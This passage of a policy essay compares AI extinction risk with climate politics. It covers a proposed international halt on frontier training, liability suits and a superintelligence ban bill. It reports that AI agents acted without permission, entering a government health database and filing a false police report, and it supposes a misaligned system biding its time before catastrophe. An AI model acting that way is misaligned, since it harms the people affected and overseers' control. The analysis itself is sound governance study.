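Richard Sutton has held this view for years. In a 2015 talk, he asked whether, if everything failed and AI killed us all, it would be so bad that humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". He told Lovely that biological extinction was not the point, since human understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Larry Page's charge of speciesism reflects a similar view.

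People with this view would die with everyone else, but would lose less by their own standards. Giving a world of AI successors its own score, instead of zero, adds their view to the example. If the nurse thought such a world was worth 5, compared with 6 for her present life, the highest risk she should accept would rise from 1.5 to 8.3 per cent. If she thought it was worth 6 or more, she should accept any risk.

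Sutton seems to regard AI as a kind of descendant, and parents often care more about their children's future than about their own, so his view is not obviously absurd. But his hope depends on AI having experiences, and nobody knows whether it does or will. If it does not, a universe full of intelligent machines would contain no one to enjoy it. A misaligned AI would be a particularly bad heir, because nobody would have chosen its goals, and they might include nothing that Sutton values.

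Even if an AI successor were worthy, that would justify sacrificing only people who had agreed to it. No survey shows how many people in the industry would welcome AI successors, but if such a person ran a frontier developer, knowing that they would die too would do very little to make them careful.

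## Who would have to act

The fourth premise of the fossil-capital objection is Malm's prediction that people who blame a danger on the whole species will do less about it. How much this matters depends on who would have to act. An appeal to humanity is accurate if nearly everyone must act, but if a few companies could end the danger by themselves, most people who hear the appeal have nothing useful to do.

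### Replacing fuel and stopping training runs

The planet will go on warming until net CO2 emissions fall to about zero, and fossil fuels still supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy. Somebody has to replace the power stations, steel furnaces, lorries and gas boilers that burn them, and a large share of the world's households own at least one such machine. Governments can tax or ration fuel at the mine, the well and the port, where they have far fewer companies to deal with. But even if the 32 producers behind half of the world's fossil CO2 are to blame, they could not safely stop by themselves. If they closed tomorrow, hospitals would lose power and food would rot before it reached the shops.

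If the leading AI developers stopped training new models tomorrow, nobody's heating would fail, and existing models would keep working. Investors would lose a lot of money, and some patients might wait longer for drugs that a better model could have found, but hardly anyone would have to replace something they own.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes problems that need an "aggregate effort" from those that depend on the "weakest link". Cutting carbon is an aggregate effort, so a country that does only half its share still contributes that half. Preventing a misaligned AI is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer could undo everyone else's caution. AI safety needs fewer participants than climate action does, but it is more likely to fail if any of them stay out.

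### A proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a plan that relies on AI development having few participants. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. The two countries would run it through an executive council, which could later admit others. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only American companies paused, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only American and Chinese companies did. The coalition would therefore try to recruit every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose sanctions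 if those offers failed.

The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training. Smaller projects would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so people could keep using it but could not train another like it.

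To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At these sites, inspectors would check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones.

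Limits on chips would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but would still allow narrower work such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

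Nearly every part of this plan takes advantage of concentration, including the chokepoints in chip manufacturing.

| Part of the plan | Why it might work | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Frontier models need thousands of expensive chips | Better algorithms, or a kind of AI that needs few chips |
| Tracking new chips | A handful of firms control the main steps in making them | New factories outside the coalition |
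| Finding existing chips | Most are in large data centres with large electricity bills | Years of further sales before the agreement starts |
| Research limits | Few people have the skills | AI systems that can do the research |
| Pressure on other countries | The two leading powers would apply it together | Either power leaving |

The most predictable threat is that training a model to a given level of capability will take less computing over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train when the agreement began would, a little over four years later, take 10²², the level at which monitoring starts. Sixteen chips, which would fit in a cupboard, would need two years to train that model at the start if each performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, but only nine days after four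 years of progress. Eventually a home computer would be enough, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor home computers even if they could.

The research limits are supposed to prevent this, but they are the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily detect a mathematician thinking of a better algorithm and explaining it to a friend. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

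Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as which models they trained. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors, so a treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls. Interviewing every human researcher would prove little if AI running in a data centre could do their work. The coalition also could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

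The plan also has political drawbacks, most of which Scher and colleagues admit. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn industrial or military secrets, and governments would gain new powers to watch researchers. They reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That reply is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would start long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

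### Why a few actors can be hard to move

Concentration helps the companies as well as the inspectors. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has a lot at stake and can see whether the others are doing their part. Five companies that might each lose hundreds of billions of dollars from a halt can easily agree to pay for lobbyists, and the industry already has a well-funded political committee, Leading the Future. Billions of people would be somewhat safer after a halt, but each has little reason to spend a weekend campaigning for it.

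Fossil fuel companies often have local political support that AI companies mostly lack. An article in Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, points out that coal, oil and gas are often popular where people produce them, because they bring well-paid jobs, payments to landowners and money for schools. The article also cites a report that opposition to data centres has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of possible investment across the United States. But a company can build its next data centre in another county or country, so local opposition may affect where AI grows more than whether it grows.

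The leading companies also have the backing of the United States, sometimes against their own stated wishes. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI could endanger humanity and that governments needed to set safeguards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, disagreed, saying that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global institutions.

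That scene partly contradicts an influential view of the problem. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, from about 2023, argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the most interest have the least leverage. It gives three reasons: power has moved from public to private hands, most governments fear driving innovation abroad, and the international system is bad at solving collective problems, as its failure on climate change shows. The first reason looks less decisive now that company leaders are asking for rules, although they may want rules that suit them. The second still describes the American government very well.

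In both climate diplomacy and AI, the countries with the least influence have good reason to want strict rules. Malawi can no more make OpenAI delay a model than low-lying island states can make China close its coal plants. But climate talks involve almost two hundred governments, and when the United States left the Paris Agreement, the others could stay in and continue to cut emissions. An AI halt would be much harder to sustain, because if either China or the United States left, the other would almost certainly follow within months.

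Just Security suggests dealing with companies that have outgrown the international system by either giving them a role in it or breaking them up. Breaking them up might well reduce their political power, but it could also create more developers that might lose control of an AI.

A treaty has succeeded against a concentrated industry before. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and spent years campaigning against controls. It changed its position in 1986, when regulation looked likely and it hoped to sell substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Having few producers made agreement easier, and so did the prospect of profits from substitutes. AI companies could continue to sell their existing models during a halt in development,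 but their investors have invested in the expectation of much more than that.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though the steps they have taken are small compared with letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced in September 2026 that a joint dialogue would meet by November. The two presidents also agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). In November, the American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

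Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, has published the gloomier view that binding rules on much of AI are close to impossible until a crisis makes them unavoidable. Stronger international rules on nuclear safety came only after Chernobyl, and stricter ones for banks only after the financial crash of 2008. This view may be right about crises such as frozen markets or a malfunctioning weapon, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Governments would need a crisis large enough to frighten them but small enough to recover from, and they cannot ensure that one happens.

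### Shared responsibility and named developers

Climate diplomats have long had to reconcile a shared problem with unequal blame. Blomquist and colleagues examine whether AI policy can do the same by asking what would follow from calling AI safety a "global public good". A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Markets supply too little of such goods because a company that pays for safety bears all the cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Calling safety a public good therefore gives governments a reason to pay for it and to cooperate.

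However, Blomquist and colleagues warn that this language could dilute the responsibility of the companies and states building advanced AI. They cite postcolonial critics of climate policy, who complain that treaties can impose the same duties on all countries for a problem that some did far more to cause. This complaint is very close to Malm and Hornborg's objection, although it comes from people who want international cooperation to work. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that AI safety requires broad cooperation, but that this must not reduce the accountability of leading developers and powerful states.

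The paper suggests, among other things, starting with national and regional rules, as governments did with aircraft and food, and building international standards on top of them. An American regulator could hold an American developer to account without waiting for international agreement. The paper also recommends that poorer countries help write the rules, because they might otherwise see safety requirements as a way to deny them the technology. It is mainly a research agenda, so it does not work out who should pay for what.

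The phrase "public good" may obscure who is responsible, a problem the paper does not fully address. If a factory stops poisoning a river, we do not usually say that it has started to provide clean water. Likewise, a developer that tests its dangerous model is not making a donation to the world, because the model would not exist without the developer. Public money makes sense for research that benefits everyone, such as better ways to detect deception in AI systems, but less sense as a reward for not releasing something dangerous.

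### Damages and injunctions

Court cases are another test of whether naming a few actors leads to action. In 2025 the climate scientists Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin published a method in *Nature* for linking economic losses to particular fossil fuel producers. They used a climate model to estimate global temperatures with and without a company's emissions, calculated how much the difference intensified extreme heat in each region, and then estimated how much income the extra heat had cost. They estimated that Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020.

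Evidence of this kind makes it harder for a company to argue that its contribution can't be separated from everyone else's, but winning damages is still difficult. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015 for about half a per cent of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake. That was roughly RWE's share of historical industrial emissions. A German court dismissed the claim in 2025 because it thought a flood was too unlikely to reach his house, but it accepted that a large emitter could, in principle, be liable for harm on the other side of the world.

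Lawyers can divide climate damages by share of emissions because the harm is additive and mostly gradual. There are victims to compensate, solvent companies to pay them and courts to decide how much. The threat of paying may persuade companies to take more care. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, be sued or judge the case, so a company's expected cost from lawsuits over extinction is zero.

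Damages would also be a weak deterrent against a disaster that people survived. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of killing a tenth of the world's population. If each life is valued at $1 million, far below the usual American figure, the deaths would cost $800 trillion, and a 1 per cent chance of them would cost $8 trillion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 1/800 of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance normally helps, because insurers charge reckless customers more. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning by Anthropic to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

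The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award punitive damages for the larger risk as well. The developer would then pay while it still had money and could still be sued. This only works if near misses come before a catastrophe, and a capable system waiting for a good opportunity might not cause any.

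A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before the harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, under which private plaintiffs can seek an injunction but not damages. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computers, and say they have had to divert money from other work.

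The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence from the defendants. They quote warnings by Altman, Amodei and Musk, and list things that AI agents have already done without permission, such as getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents matter legally because a judge may hesitate to shut down an industry over a forecast. They make it harder to argue that the companies have their systems under control, though they do not prove that extinction is likely.

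The suit could still fail. A judge might decide that a question this large belongs to Congress, and an order against five companies would not bind developers in China. In a similar case about oil, a court in The Hague ordered Shell in 2021 to cut emissions, including those of its customers, by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024, partly because Shell could have complied by selling less fuel while other companies supplied the same customers. AI developers will surely also argue that others would replace them, and the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that stopping these five would gain a useful delay.

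### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Legislators can restrict AI companies without proving that they have broken an existing law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have the department monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An individual who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements and use export controls to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

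The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might cover models people already use at work, which would make the bill much more expensive and give the industry many more allies. Another part of the definition, covering systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the danger.

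Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported on 2 December that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which will make hearings and perhaps a vote more likely. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

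### What appeals to humanity do

Sanders seems to think he can both speak for humanity and name opponents. He built his case on human survival (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*), and in the same speech he told Congress to stand up to "the Big Tech oligarchs" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The San Francisco plaintiffs say AI could kill every human being and then list the companies they want to stop. Scher and colleagues begin with human extinction and end with limits on specific chips. In all these examples, describing humanity as the potential victim has not obscured who would have to act.

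Experiments on climate change give mixed support to Malm's prediction, which is about a different message, that humanity is the cause. In 2016 Nick Obradovich and Scott Guenther reported that emphasising people's collective responsibility for causing climate change increased donations by about 7 per cent among members of an environmental group and by about 50 per cent among the general public. Emphasising personal responsibility made no significant difference. This is some evidence against Malm's claim that if everyone is to blame, no one is, although giving a little money to a campaign is easier than confronting an industry.

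A 2013 experiment by the communication researcher S. Mo Jang gives Malm more support. Americans who read about their own country's excessive energy use were more inclined to attribute climate change to natural causes than those who read about China's. People may resist a message that partly blames them, so a campaign that blames somebody else could have an advantage. But the experiment used a foreign country as the alternative, and Americans who blame China for AI risk may decide to build AI faster to compete.

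Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In three experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against one of the main complaints of AI ethics researchers, at least as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about politicians, who have limited time and can pass only so many laws.

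None of these experiments compared a message that blames humanity with one that blames companies, so they do not settle the fourth premise. Recent American politics suggests that a visible target helps. Giella cites a poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, yet the measures that voters passed in November restricted data centres. Data centres are in specific places and can raise their neighbours' electricity bills. Many of those voters were probably thinking about their bills rather than human extinction.

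Blaming humanity is most likely to do damage when it makes AI sound unstoppable. The San Francisco plaintiffs object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". A legislator who believes that the control of fire led more or less automatically to superintelligence will see little point in a law against training it. Amodei holds a version of this belief and still asks for regulation, so it need not lead to despair. But he asks for a slower race, while people who want to stop the race altogether tend to describe it as a choice made by particular companies.

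An appeal to humanity as the victim has a practical advantage over a campaign against the whole AI industry, because people who work in the industry can support it. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes one from OpenAI's safety team, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would depend on people like him, since inspectors would need researchers to answer questions honestly and report colleagues who broke the rules.
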